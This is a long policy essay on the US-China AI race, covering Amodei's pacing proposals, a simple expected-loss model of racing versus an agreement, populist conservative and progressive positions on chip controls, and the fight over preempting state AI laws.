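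This looks like evidence that beliefs about alignment risk change people's policies even when their timelines don't change. But Amodei's timeline may have shortened too, since his other reason was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since the summer. He still wanted to deny China chips, so he became more cautious without giving up on an American lead.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) says he thinks the risk of disaster from building AI depends on how carefully developers train, test and monitor their models, and isn't fixed like the odds of a dice roll. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, with little argument, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. The complaint is fair, because careful work reduces the risk from today's models but nobody has yet tried it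 on a superintelligence.

### Does a lead buy time for safety?

Amodei wants America to stay ahead of China partly so that AI can be built more carefully. In January, he argued that denying China chips would give democracies a buffer they could use to do this. Anthropic adds that when Chinese labs are close behind, companies are more likely to release models without enough testing, and governments are more reluctant to regulate.

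Amodei and Lifland both expect AGI soon, but they disagree about how long alignment will take, and how much a lead over China can improve safety depends on that. Amodei believes that an extra year or two, used well, could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, says on behalf of the AI Futures Project that making the risk very small would take many years, and that America's lead is nowhere near that long. Anthropic puts the lead at "at least several months". The lead that Anthropic hopes for would provide enough time if alignment takes 18 months, but if it takes ten years, only an agreement with China could.

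A lead is also useless unless the leader uses it to slow down. American companies compete with each other as well as with China, and a two-year lead over Chinese labs wouldn't stop OpenAI from worrying about Google. To address this, Amodei's September plan calls for companies in democracies to agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. He says this will need government help because some forms of coordination are legally difficult. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman also thinks development needs to slow down. So far the companies have mostly agreed on the principle.

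### Could anyone verify a deal?

In January, Amodei wrote that he couldn't see how to persuade authoritarian countries to stop, partly because there was no "meaningful enforcement mechanism". He saw some chance of global restraint only on biological weapons, since even dictators don't want terrorists to have them. By September he had made coordination with authoritarian governments the third step of his plan, "to the extent this is possible". His first step might help with verification, since outside evaluators would work inside each company with access like an employee's. Anthropic has promised to let them in, but Chinese labs have made no such promise in response.

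Kokotajlo and MIRI's staff are more optimistic about verification, because large data centres are hard to hide. One of Tegmark's readers thought this advantage would not last, because dangerous AI might need only a home server within ten years. MIRI's proposed ban on research is meant to prevent that. No two countries have ever tried to verify a limit on AI, so there is no decisive evidence either way. The think tank IFP recommends that the US use its AI talks with China to start preparing verification measures, which would be worth doing on either view.

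The two sides also disagree about whether an American lead makes a deal more likely. Anthropic says talks with China have the best prospects when America is far ahead. Beijing's first response was hostile. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that after Amodei's September essay, China's commerce ministry accused America of "pursuing technological hegemony in AI". Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, complained that Amodei wanted China's cooperation while openly trying to widen the American lead. The ministry wants American chips and would object to chip controls in any case, so its response is weak evidence of what Beijing would accept in private. But it doesn't support the idea that pressure makes China more willing to cooperate.

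### How bad would Chinese dominance be?

Dictators need people to carry out their orders, and people sometimes refuse. Amodei fears that AI will remove this limit by watching everyone and running the drones that suppress dissent, so that nobody can ever overthrow the government. He thinks the Chinese Communist Party has the clearest path to this kind of rule. As evidence, Anthropic cites Xinjiang, where the state already uses facial recognition and biometric data to control the population.

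That is good evidence of how the Party treats people under its rule, but much weaker evidence that it would try to rule everyone else. One of Tegmark's readers argued that people who live far from both countries are more likely to be hit by American bombs than Chinese ones. The Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* objects instead that an AI nobody controls would not distinguish between countries inside and outside Amodei's coalition.

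Another reader pointed out that people can fear Chinese rule equally and still give it different probabilities. Permanent authoritarianism requires somebody to stay in control of AI, so its probability is the chance that humans keep control multiplied by the chance of authoritarianism if they do. If the second number is 60%, someone who is 90% sure that humans will keep control should put permanent authoritarianism at 54%, while someone who gives that a 20% chance should put it at 12%. The second person may appear relaxed about Beijing but is mainly worried about humans losing control of AI.

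People also disagree about whether Beijing is racing. Anthropic thinks the Chinese Communist Party is highly motivated to lead in AI. China's latest Five-Year Plan, from March 2026, says only that the country will explore paths to general AI, which the publication Transformer reads as a sign that it hasn't committed to a particular path. If China isn't trying to reach AGI first, America risks much less by slowing down.

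### A small model

These beliefs can be put into a simple model. The numbers are illustrative and aren't anyone's estimates. Suppose that a catastrophe in which humans lose control of AI has a cost of 100, and Chinese dominance has a cost of 30. If America races, the probability of catastrophe is *r* and the probability of Chinese dominance is 10%. An agreement cuts the probability of catastrophe to *r*/4, because it gives researchers more time, but raises the probability of Chinese dominance to 40%, because America gives up its lead and China might cheat. The expected loss from each policy is the cost of each bad outcome times its probability, added together:

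- Racing: 100*r* + (0.10 × 30) = 100*r* + 3
- Agreement: 100(*r*/4) + (0.40 × 30) = 25*r* + 12

The two expected losses are equal when 75*r* = 9, which makes *r* 12%. Someone who thinks *r* is 5% should race, since the expected loss is 8 from racing and 13.25 from an agreement. Someone who thinks *r* is 40% should want the agreement, since the expected loss is 43 from racing and 22 from an agreement. Neither formula contains a date for AGI, so these two people could both expect it in 2028.

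The threshold moves a lot when the other assumptions change:

| Assumption changed | Racing | Agreement | Agreement is better if *r* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100*r* + 3 | 25*r* + 12 | 12% |
| Chinese dominance costs 60 | 100*r* + 6 | 25*r* + 24 | 24% |
| Chinese dominance costs 3 | 100*r* + 0.3 | 25*r* + 1.2 | 1.2% |
| America spends its lead on safety, which halves the risk from racing | 50*r* + 3 | 25*r* + 12 | 36% |
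| Verification is poor, so an agreement only halves the risk | 100*r* + 3 | 50*r* + 12 | 18% |
| Beijing isn't racing, so an agreement raises the chance of dominance only to 15% | 100*r* + 3 | 25*r* + 4.5 | 2% |

Human extinction would also prevent every future generation from existing, and someone who cares about those generations might well think it more than thirty times as bad as Chinese dominance. That person could reasonably rate the harm of Chinese dominance at 3, though the number may look absurdly low.

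Amodei estimates a 10 to 25% chance of catastrophe. If that estimate is used for *r*, it includes values on both sides of the 12% threshold, so the basic model doesn't settle whether he should prefer racing or an agreement. But if a lead halves the risk, racing is better across his whole range. His position therefore seems to depend more on believing that America would use its lead well than on optimism about alignment. Kokotajlo puts the risk above 50%, which favours an agreement in every row of the table.

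The model leaves out policies that combine elements of racing and an agreement. Amodei, for example, wants to deny China chips and also slow American companies down.

### How timelines come back in

Timelines matter again if they change one of the inputs. Suppose inspectors need five years to build a working verification system. If AGI is ten years away, they have time, and the basic model applies. If AGI is two years away, an agreement signed today relies on trust and might cut the risk of catastrophe only to 0.9*r*. Its expected loss is then 90*r* + 12, which is worse than racing unless *r* is above 90%. A person who puts *r* at 40% would want an agreement if AGI were ten years away and would race if it were two, as the sorting thesis predicts.

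China's chip shortage has a similar effect. If AGI arrives while China still can't make enough chips, racing might well keep the chance of Chinese dominance at 10%. If it arrives after China has built its own chip industry, the chance might be 30% even if America races. The threshold would then fall to 4%, so long timelines would weaken the case for racing.

But short timelines also leave less time to solve alignment, which makes racing less attractive. Someone might put *r* at 40% if AGI is two years away and 5% if it is twenty years away. If verification works in both cases, this person should want an agreement in the first case and a race in the second. Whether an earlier AGI makes racing more or less attractive overall depends on which of these effects is largest.

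Governments can also change the timeline. Lifland wants America to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and show Beijing that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If talks failed and China seemed determined to build superintelligence anyway, he would have America resume as slowly as it could without losing while trying to slow China down, a policy that would look a lot like Amodei's.

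## Why do populist conservatives want to confront China and also regulate AI?

Populist conservatives mostly start from distrust of the companies that build powerful AI, rather than from forecasts about the technology, as Dario Amodei and Daniel Kokotajlo do. They want to stop those companies from selling advanced technology to China, and they want the government to regulate what the companies do at home.

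Many other Republicans think America has to beat China and should therefore regulate AI lightly, because regulation slows companies down. At a Senate hearing on "rogue" AI agents on 30 September 2026, Rick Scott of Florida repeatedly warned that the Chinese Communist Party "wants to destroy our way of life", according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). Joni Ernst of Iowa acknowledged people's fears about AI but said, "What we don't want to do is fall behind China."

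Josh Hawley, the Missouri Republican who chaired the hearing, also wants to beat China. He says that to do so, America needs to "constrain their ability to leverage our own technology" (Mitchell 2026, *Inside ‘the Most Brutal Fight in Washington’*). If America's lead comes from technology that China can't get, domestic rules threaten that lead less than Scott and Ernst suppose.

Rules also differ in how much they would slow the US down. A law against chatbots that groom children wouldn't slow anyone who designs missiles or trains a frontier model. A government power to hold back the best new models might delay American companies by months, and their lead over Chinese labs may be only about six months. So the argument that the US must deregulate to beat China has some force against the strictest rules, but almost none against many of the rules that populists talk about most.

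### Who holds both views?

Hawley is the clearest case. He introduced a bill that would ban imports of AI technology from China and exports to it, and stop American companies from investing in Chinese AI. The bills that congressional leaders agreed to attach to the 2026 defence bill are much narrower, covering only chips and the machines that make them.

On domestic AI regulation, Hawley works mainly with Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut. In October 2025 they introduced the GUARD Act, which would bar companies from offering AI companions to children. Another of their bills would have the Department of Energy test advanced AI and assess the risk of "adverse AI incidents". These include loss of control, a foreign adversary turning a system into a weapon, and serious damage to civil liberties, competition or the job market, which together cover nearly all of the populists' worries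 about AI. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that the two senators pressed congressional leaders for a vote in September 2026, writing that "Industry-led evaluations are not enough". Later that month Hawley told a hearing that AI agents are "a product" and announced a third bill, which would make companies liable for designing them recklessly and users liable for deploying them recklessly.

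Steve Bannon, chief strategist in Trump's first White House, attacks AI companies on his podcast, *War Room*. On 15 September 2026, at a Washington event called the Pro-Human Assembly, he said America should immediately "quarantine every aspect of the ecosystem of artificial intelligence" from the Chinese Communist Party, then turn to domestic regulation. "No chips, no black marketed chips, no free ride off American technology," he said, according to *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit* (Curi, 2026). He also said Americans would no longer be "supplicants to the oligarchs".

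Amy Kremer, who chairs the advocacy group Humans First, came to AI policy from the Tea Party, the anti-government movement of the Obama years, and helped organise the rally that preceded the Capitol riot of January 2021. She got involved after hearing about protests against data centres, and has said that if anyone had predicted this a year earlier, she would have told them to "put down the crack pipe" (Raw Story, *Trump's tech allies are losing a fight they didn't see coming*). In October 2026 her group published an "America First AI Policy" that combines AI guardrails with export controls and visa restrictions (Gold, *Conservative AI safety group proposes export controls, visa restrictions*, 2026).

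American Compass, Oren Cass's think tank, lobbies for chip controls. In 2026 it wrote with Heritage Action and the Foundation for American Innovation to the two most senior House Republicans, Speaker Mike Johnson and Majority Leader Steve Scalise, asking them to keep the OVERWATCH, Chip Security and MATCH bills in the final defence bill. The groups pointed out that the House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved all three, the closest vote being 36 to 8 for MATCH. American Compass is also worried about AI at home, and its director of programs, Brad Littlejohn, has complained that AI companies push dangerous, addictive products on children and have too much market power.

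For some other well-known figures, the evidence is mainly about AI regulation rather than China. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, says Trump asked her to introduce her "Trump America AI Act", which would set one national rulebook to protect "children, creators, conservatives, and communities". She argues that every other industry is regulated, and says technology companies contact her "every single day" to push back. Ron DeSantis, the governor of Florida, objected when Trump moved against state AI laws in December 2025. He was defending regulation by the states, which is little evidence of his views on China.

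Michael Toscano, who directs the technology initiative at the Institute for Family Studies, is the least hawkish of the group. His institute endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) alongside the American Federation of Teachers, a technology institute of the AFL-CIO union federation, and Pause AI. He wants the White House to set up a council where its technology advisers would have to listen to religious Americans. He doesn't think Silicon Valley has the wisdom to answer moral questions alone.

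### What holds the position together?

In September 2025 many of these people met at the National Conservatism Conference in Washington, where AI was a constant subject. Hawley argued there that AI as it was developing "only entrenches the power of the people who are already the most powerful", according to WORLD's *The right's looming war over AI*. For populists, this is a reason both to regulate the companies and to stop them from trading with Beijing, because they think the companies use their influence in Washington to resist regulation and to keep that trade open. Bannon told Mitchell that the "Broligarchs" were trying to persuade the White House that they could safely give the Chinese Communist Party "the entire ecosystem as far as AI is concerned".

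The most direct link between the two positions is the belief that loyalty to the nation comes before loyalty to a company. Bannon told the conference he wasn't sure that people in Silicon Valley were dedicated to the United States, and he didn't want them making decisions for Americans. To someone who thinks this way, a company that sells a powerful chip to China and one that releases a dangerous chatbot have both put profits before Americans, so confronting China and regulating AI look like one policy.

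Concern about jobs connects the two positions less well. Bannon says that people's twenties are the most important decade for getting into a profession, and that AI is "blocking that" in administrative, managerial and junior technical work. This supports regulating AI, but keeping Nvidia's chips out of China wouldn't protect those jobs. The two positions are linked because populists also want to rebuild American manufacturing, and many of them blame the loss of factories on companies that moved production to China. They see AI as a second case of executives getting rich while workers lose jobs.

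Concern for children is an even better reason to regulate, and it has very little to do with China. Toscano has used it to argue against the whole idea of an AI race. At NatCon he complained that the government was in effect asking families to give up everything, even their children's happiness, to beat China. Someone who agrees could still support chip controls, but wouldn't accept the race as an excuse for leaving chatbots unregulated.

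Some populist conservatives also object on religious grounds to *transhumanism*, the project of using technology to take people beyond their natural limits or replace them with something greater. Rachel Bovard, who opened the conference, said that there is "no such thing as a transhuman conservatism". Joe Allen, who works on Bannon's podcast, told Woolf in *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* that building something greater than the human mind is "among the most blasphemous endeavors" a person could attempt, and called the result a de facto god. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI thinks the right's main concern is man's place in the cosmos, because evangelicals believe that God made people in his image and that nothing should supersede them.

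The religious objection to building a machine god applies to Chinese and American labs alike. It gives believers a reason to keep chips from Chinese labs, but at least as good a reason to want a treaty under which nobody builds one. Bernie Sanders, the left-wing senator from Vermont, called for a treaty with Xi Jinping to pause advanced AI at the same event where Bannon called for a quarantine. Both men think that AI is dangerous and that its owners have too much power. Bannon's nationalism probably explains why he drew the opposite conclusion about China.

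### One position or an alliance?

Few people hold all of these reasons at once. Mitchell, who covers the White House for the conservative Daily Signal, describes four coalitions competing for Trump's attention:

- The *tech accelerationists* want fast development with few rules. Bannon places David Sacks and Elon Musk among them, and some experts regard the investor Marc Andreessen as their leader.
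- The *populists*, led by people like Bannon, want to protect jobs and rebuild manufacturing.
- The *pro-family* coalition, which includes Toscano, is concerned with children and human dignity.
- The *national security* coalition worries that technology companies are advancing China's interests, and clashed with the administration over Nvidia's chip sales.

Tim Estes, who runs a company that makes the internet safer for children, told Mitchell that the last three coalitions had allied against the accelerationists. Their alliance helps explain why support for confronting China and support for regulating AI so often go together. Parents angry about chatbots and hawks angry about chip sales have the same opponents, so each group has a reason to support the other's cause. Estes puts the alliance at more than 80% of Trump's base, but he belongs to it and cited no survey for the figure.

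Opponents can break up an alliance by making a deal with one part of it. For instance, Trump could give parents a child-safety law and still sell chips to China. Hawley and Bannon would be harder to satisfy because they want both to confront China and to regulate AI.

### The fight over state AI laws

The best evidence that populists sincerely want to regulate AI is their fight against *preemption*, federal law or orders that block states from making their own AI rules. In 2025 House Republicans put a ten-year ban on state AI regulation into Trump's huge budget bill, the "One Big Beautiful Bill", and few people noticed. Marjorie Taylor Greene, then a Republican congresswoman from Georgia, voted for the bill, and later wrote that she was "adamantly OPPOSED" to the ban and would have voted no had she known about it. The House had passed the bill by 215 votes to 214, so a no vote from her could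 have defeated it.

According to Salon, the Senate softened the ban so that states that regulated AI would instead lose federal broadband money. Critics still objected. Arkansas governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders, Trump's former press secretary, and 16 other Republican governors wrote to congressional leaders. They endorsed Trump's "vision of American AI dominance" but refused to support a provision that took away states' power to protect their citizens. Advocates of deregulation argue that these two positions are incompatible.

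Hawley, Rand Paul of Kentucky and Ron Johnson of Wisconsin opposed the ban in the Senate. Republicans had 53 seats, so if only these three joined every Democrat in voting to remove the ban, the vote would be 50 to 50, one short of what an amendment needs. Blackburn's vote could therefore decide the outcome. She negotiated a compromise with Ted Cruz of Texas, the ban's main champion, that would have shortened the ban to five years and added some exemptions. Bannon and others contacted her office in outrage, and the deal collapsed. "You just can't let these tech bros not have any regulations for a decade," Bannon told the *Wall Street Journal* that night.

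In the early hours of 1 July 2025, Blackburn and Maria Cantwell, a Democrat from Washington state, offered an amendment to remove the ban. The amendment passed 99 to 1, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina against. Senators agreed much less than the margin suggests. Even Cruz voted for the amendment, because by then he knew he had lost.

Opposing preemption doesn't necessarily mean wanting strict rules. Greene's complaint was partly about states' rights. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator who campaigned against the ban, wants Texas to remain a "light touch regulation state", but with guardrails so that companies don't "beta-test on our kids".

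Supporters of preemption kept trying:

| Date | Proposal | Main backers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| May to July 2025 | Ten-year ban on state AI regulation, later cut to five years with exemptions | Ted Cruz (R) | Senate removed it, 99 to 1 |
| November 2025 | Block on states enforcing their AI laws | House Republican leaders | Left out of the 2025 defence bill |
| December 2025 | Executive order to challenge state laws in court and draft a federal replacement | Trump, David Sacks, Michael Kratsios | Signed on 11 December |
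| June 2026 | Three-year override as part of a federal AI framework | Jay Obernolte (R), Lori Trahan (D) | Published as a draft |
| September 2026 | Override of state laws, plus a federal power to block unsafe models | John Thune (R), Ted Cruz (R), Amy Klobuchar (D) | Under negotiation, with no text published by mid-September |

The November attempt, which Quinlan described in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (2025), failed in the same defence bill from which leaders dropped the GAIN AI Act. The technology industry thus won on chips and lost on state laws within a few days. Trump then acted alone, issuing an order on 11 December that created a task force under the attorney general to sue states over their AI laws. It also directed Sacks and Kratsios, his science adviser, to recommend a federal law that would override state laws that conflict with the administration's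 policy. Conservatives again objected loudly, although the White House had already revised the order under pressure from Trump's supporters. The final version exempted child-safety laws from the planned override.

An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the administration still needed Congress. In 2026, proposals to override state AI laws began to offer something in exchange. In June, Obernolte and Trahan combined their three-year override with a plan to write existing federal AI programmes into law (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). One safety group complained that their plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call, 2026, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*).

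The Senate negotiators went further in September. According to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, their draft would require developers of the most advanced models to design them to prevent catastrophes. It would also let the government block the release of a model it judged unsafe, though the company could challenge the decision in court. The negotiators were still arguing about who would run the safety tests. Cruz, who in 2025 wanted to bar states from regulating AI for a decade, was now one of three senators writing the bill.

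This kind of offer could divide the populists. Blackburn's bill would create a single federal rulebook, so she seems willing to give up some state power for federal rules she likes. Joe Allen wants states to "throw sand in the gears" of harmful AI, and he might see even a well-written federal law as a defeat if it stopped states from doing so.

### Do AGI timelines matter to them?

Bannon talks as if an enormous change is coming soon. On his podcast in 2025, he said that Amodei, Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman were describing a "Big Bang" for AI, and he predicted "the most fundamental radical transformation in all human history" and said, "It must be stopped." He has also called AI "the most dangerous technology in the history of mankind", according to AlterNet's *Trump’s former chief strategist now warns*. He gives no date in these remarks, and he gets his sense of urgency from executives whose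 motives he despises.

Distrust of the companies can just as easily lead people to dismiss such forecasts. The investor Roger McNamee, who criticises the same companies, told Woolf that they talk about existential risk because they need to raise trillions of dollars. He argued that a statistical process applied to old data can't end the world.

Allen sounds much less certain than Bannon about how fast AI will improve, although they work on the same podcast. In January 2026 he told Mitchell that AI couldn't yet take Americans' jobs, but that drastic job losses would follow if its abilities kept increasing. He still wanted states to impede AI companies as much as possible. He has also said that conservatives range in their expectations from Alex Jones, the conspiracy broadcaster, who takes the singularity "entirely too seriously", to mainstream conservatives who don't know or care about the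 technology.

The others mostly don't make forecasts. Hawley warned at NatCon that AI "threatens the common man's liberty", but his complaint is about who controls the technology. Kremer talks about power and money, and Blackburn talks about children and creators. American Compass cites AI development, cyberwarfare and military modernisation in its case for the chip bills, but doesn't mention AGI. Littlejohn came a little closer to a forecast when he wrote that AI is a technology "we still (for now) have power to steer".

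If they all learned that AGI wouldn't arrive until 2080, Hawley would still want to stop American investment in Chinese AI. He would also still want to hold companies responsible when their agents hack a hospital, since agents have already hacked outside companies and government websites. Toscano's case about children wouldn't change. Bannon's argument about jobs would be weaker, because AI that can't match a person in most office work will replace fewer people, and his talk of a Big Bang would make no sense. But his quarrel with the "oligarchs" and his hostility to the Chinese Communist Party wouldn't change.

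AGI timelines matter somewhat to the bill to test advanced AI, because testing for loss of control is more urgent if very capable systems are close. Hawley and Blumenthal wrote in their letter that Congress can't delay much longer, but the reason they gave was the hacking that AI agents had already done.

So Hawley and American Compass belong with the military hawks, whose support for denying China chips doesn't rest on a forecast. Bannon expects AI to transform the world soon and wants to keep chips from China, a combination the sorting thesis predicts. But he also wants to restrain American companies, which makes him a counterexample to the claim that short timelines lead people to race.

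### Trump, donors and the conservatives who disagree

On 14 September 2026, the day before Bannon spoke at the Pro-Human Assembly, Trump wrote that "AI taking over the World" was a hoax. The populists, most of whom support Trump, therefore have to attack his policy, and they usually do so by blaming his advisers. Bannon called the White House technology office "basically captive", and Kremer says her campaign is "really not about President Trump" but about Congress doing its job. Blackburn put Trump's name on her bill. After Trump signed a weakened order on AI oversight in 2026, Kremer still called it a victory.

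Bannon warned in December 2025 that Trump's push for lightly regulated AI was a trap that would unite left and right against the president, according to AlterNet's *Bannon warns Trump is walking into trap*. He also blames the push for some of the president's lost support among young people, though this is hard to assess because they have many other reasons to be unhappy with Trump.

Technology investors push Republicans away from regulation by funding super PACs, groups that can spend without limit on elections, to oppose candidates who want strict AI rules. The industry also has many sincere allies in the party. Speaker Johnson prefers voluntary standards, and Senate Majority Leader John Thune thinks some "light touch" regulation will eventually be necessary, according to Raw Story's *MAGA senator creating a mess for Trump over president's newest obsession* (2026). Sacks dismissed Humans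 First as "a censorship power play dressed up in safety language". Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute, a pro-Trump think tank, takes a middle position. He wants to hold "big tech elites" accountable but fears that too much regulation would make the US lose the race to China.

Douglas Farrar, a former Biden official, was too pessimistic when he told Axios in November 2025 that the populists had "lost their ability to influence Trump's policy agenda" (*How AI fractured the bipartisan anti-Big Tech alliance*). The White House changed its preemption order within weeks. But the populists have been much better at blocking measures than at passing them. The ban on state laws needed a Senate majority, which a few Republicans could deny it, whereas Hawley's bills need 60 Senate votes, consent from a reluctant Speaker and Trump's signature.

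Populist conservatives need Democrats to get 60 votes in the Senate, and that alliance is awkward. In April 2025 Bannon praised Lina Khan, who was Biden's chief competition regulator. By November she was helping Zohran Mamdani, the incoming mayor of New York, prepare for office, and Bannon wanted the government to investigate whether Mamdani was in the country legally. Humans First began as a bipartisan group, but its organisers separated the left and right wings after deciding that they used different political language.

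## Why do advocates of restraint and some progressives reject an AI cold war?

Steve Bannon and Bernie Sanders distrust the same AI companies, but Bannon wants to cut China off from American technology, while Sanders wants a treaty with China. Sanders is closer to the Americans who think rivalry with China is a large part of the danger.

These opponents of an AI cold war make two separate arguments, and a person could accept either one and reject the other. Advocates of *restraint*, the foreign-policy school that wants fewer American military commitments and less rivalry with other great powers, mainly fear war. They think chip controls and talk of a race make China more hostile, push it to build its own chips and make a war more likely. Many progressives worry more about the effects at home. They expect a cold war to bring bigger military budgets, suspicion of Asian Americans and more power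 for large companies, all at workers' expense.

### What do chip controls cost?

The Quincy Institute, a Washington think tank, is the best-known home of the restraint school. Two long essays from outside the institute apply similar reasoning to AI. *A Costly Illusion of Control* appeared in The Cairo Review in mid-2025. Graylin, who had spent 35 years helping American companies build technology businesses in China, followed in 2026 with *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*.

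According to the Cairo Review essay, the controls have cost chip companies and their suppliers hundreds of billions of dollars, leaving them less to spend on research. China retaliated by restricting exports of rare earths and other critical minerals, which stopped production at some electric car makers. The essay doesn't explain the basis for its chip industry figure, which may well be too high. Advanced chips have been scarce enough that senators voted to make Nvidia serve American customers first, so Nvidia probably had other buyers for the chips it couldn't sell in China.

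A more damaging charge, which Sacks and Huang also make, is that the controls backfire because Huawei gains Nvidia's Chinese customers and America loses the influence that comes from China's dependence on it. Graylin accepts that limits on chipmaking machines have held China back, but thinks they have also clearly sped up its search for alternatives. He estimates that the gap between the best American and Chinese models shrank from 12–14 months to two or three while Washington was tightening the controls. MIRI estimates a larger gap of about six months, though nobody disputes that Chinese labs are close behind.

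Events in 2026 tested part of this argument. If denying China American chips drives it to build its own, offering to sell it the H200 should have slowed that effort. But Beijing restricted imports of the chip, and in November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a "paucity of orders" while the Chinese tried to build their own chip industry, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Advocates of restraint can answer that years of controls taught Beijing not to rely on American suppliers. They're probably right, but in that case loosening the controls now won't make Beijing willing to rely on them again.

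Graylin also disputes the military case for controls. He argues that armed forces need models they have tested, certified and built into their operations, and it can take the Pentagon more than a year to clear a model for secret work. He cites reports that American planners used a 20-month-old Claude model for the recent operations against Iran. If so, a lead of a few months in the laboratory made no difference in that war. This argument is good for planning software but weaker for cyber attacks, because a hacker can use a new model on the day it comes out. Graylin replies that cyber advantages don't last either, because rival companies soon match them.

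The Cairo Review essay is less convincing on military questions. It claims that the companies building China's most advanced models have "little or no links to China's military", but the requests for DeepSeek's models in the procurement records show that the military uses those companies' products, whether or not the companies sought its business.

Neither essay calls for an end to all controls. Graylin would limit them to genuine military threats and weapons of mass destruction. He also grants that some controls might gain America time in a war. The Cairo Review essay suggests building trust by easing controls on hardware that runs finished models.

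### How could a race lead to war?

The main danger described in the Cairo Review essay is that America and China could fight over AGI before either has it. Suppose both governments believe that whoever builds AGI first will gain a decisive strategic advantage. The leading American companies keep their best work secret, so Beijing can't tell how close they are. It might conclude they are nearly there and attack their data centres with hackers or missiles. It might also move against Taiwan when it otherwise wouldn't have, because a Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes the advanced chips those data centres use.

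In this scenario, a false belief among China's leaders that America is about to build AGI is as dangerous as a true one, because they might attack even if AGI were thirty years away.

Beijing doesn't seem to believe this at present. Rinehart and Chan both think AGI isn't its main goal, and the essay suggests that Chinese officials probably haven't thought through what a decisive advantage would imply. That makes an attack less likely for now. It also gives advocates of restraint a good reason to dislike race talk, because American politicians who keep saying that the winner takes everything might eventually persuade Beijing.

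According to the essay, American policy "will continue to preclude" an international system for AI safety. This prediction has held up only moderately well. The US and Chinese governments began a formal dialogue about AI in September 2026, while strict chip controls were still in force, but they have not agreed on any limits.

### Graylin's stag hunt

People who think America has to race China on AI often describe the situation as a prisoner's dilemma. Graylin thinks much of it is closer to a *stag hunt*. Two hunters can catch a stag together, which feeds each of them for a month, or they can catch hares separately, which last a week. A hunter who goes after the stag alone gets nothing.

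| | China hunts the stag | China hunts hares |
|---|---|---|
| **America hunts the stag** | Both eat for a month | America gets nothing; China eats for a week |
| **America hunts hares** | America eats for a week; China gets nothing | Both eat for a week |

Neither hunter has a reason to break an agreement to hunt the stag, because a hunter who does gets a week's food instead of a month's. Each only needs to be confident enough that the other will turn up, which with these numbers means a chance above 7/30, or about 23%. Talking beforehand is therefore much more useful than in a prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better by cheating whatever the other does.

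Graylin compares superintelligence to a stag that America is hunting alone, while China collects hares by using ordinary AI in factories and selling it to poorer countries. He thinks America should do the same, and pursue superintelligence with China later, once both know how to manage the risks.

A stag hunt assumes that nobody can catch the stag alone. Amodei and Aschenbrenner think America can build superintelligence without China's help and would gain enormously from doing it first. If they're right, America isn't in a stag hunt. Graylin doesn't really think America would fail to build it, either. He thinks rivals would soon copy it, as the Soviet Union did four years after the first American atomic bomb. So he and Amodei disagree about how long a lead would last, and the choice of game can't settle that.

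Graylin accepts that the national security side of the contest is more like a repeated prisoner's dilemma. He says the "mathematically optimal strategy" for such a game is tit-for-tat, which means cooperating first and then copying the other side's last move. That's an overstatement, because no strategy is best against every opponent. Tit-for-tat also works only if both sides expect to keep playing, and a country with a decisive advantage could end the game.

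In *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, Martin and Kelly (2026) argue that mutual restraint on the most advanced AI is the rational choice for each country. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) thinks a pact could work without trust if it included shared warning signs and enforceable brakes. Enforcement would depend on the kinds of checks that MIRI and Kokotajlo have tried to design.

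### Does the restraint argument need a timeline?

Graylin gives no date for AGI, and his argument doesn't need one because it rests on the belief that catching up is easy. That belief puts him in the half of Sullivan and Feldman's grid where chip controls lose much of their value. If he learned that AGI was coming in 2028, he could still say that China would have it by 2029.

The Cairo Review essay predicted very fast progress towards AGI through 2026 and 2027, and said developers would probably be close to it well within a decade. It used this short timeline to argue against the chip controls. Some supporters admit that the controls could take ten years to give America a clear advantage, and the essay argued that by then AGI would be near and China would have better chips of its own. The essay is therefore a counterexample to the claim that people who expect AGI soon want to deny China chips.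 Its argument looks weaker now, because by January 2026 one of Alibaba's leading AI scientists was already blaming a shortage of computing power for China's poor odds of taking the lead.

### Sanders changes his reasons

Sanders opposed a cold war with China long before he worried about superintelligence. In a 2021 *Foreign Affairs* essay, he compared the rush to confront Beijing with the war on terror, which had cost trillions of dollars and encouraged bigotry against Muslims. He linked fearmongering about China to a rise in hate crimes against Asian Americans. He also recalled that American corporations had pushed for open trade with China twenty years earlier, and that workers had lost their jobs as a result. Sanders made this progressive argument more than a year before ChatGPT came out, and it doesn't depend on when AGI arrives, or on AI at all.

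At first his complaint about AI was also about who gets the money. In June 2026 he introduced a bill to create a public wealth fund, funded by a one-time tax on the stock of the largest AI companies, according to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026). Someone could support that bill even if they expected AI to do nothing worse than make a few investors very rich.

By September, Sanders was talking about humans losing control of AI. He argued that Reagan and Gorbachev had negotiated an arms agreement to prevent nuclear war and that "Trump and Xi must do the same" to keep AI under human control, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders Urges 'Great Deal Maker' Trump to Forge 'Comprehensive' AI Treaty* (2026). Two days later he hosted a briefing on AI for other senators. On 23 September he and Greg Casar, the Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive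 Caucus, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act.

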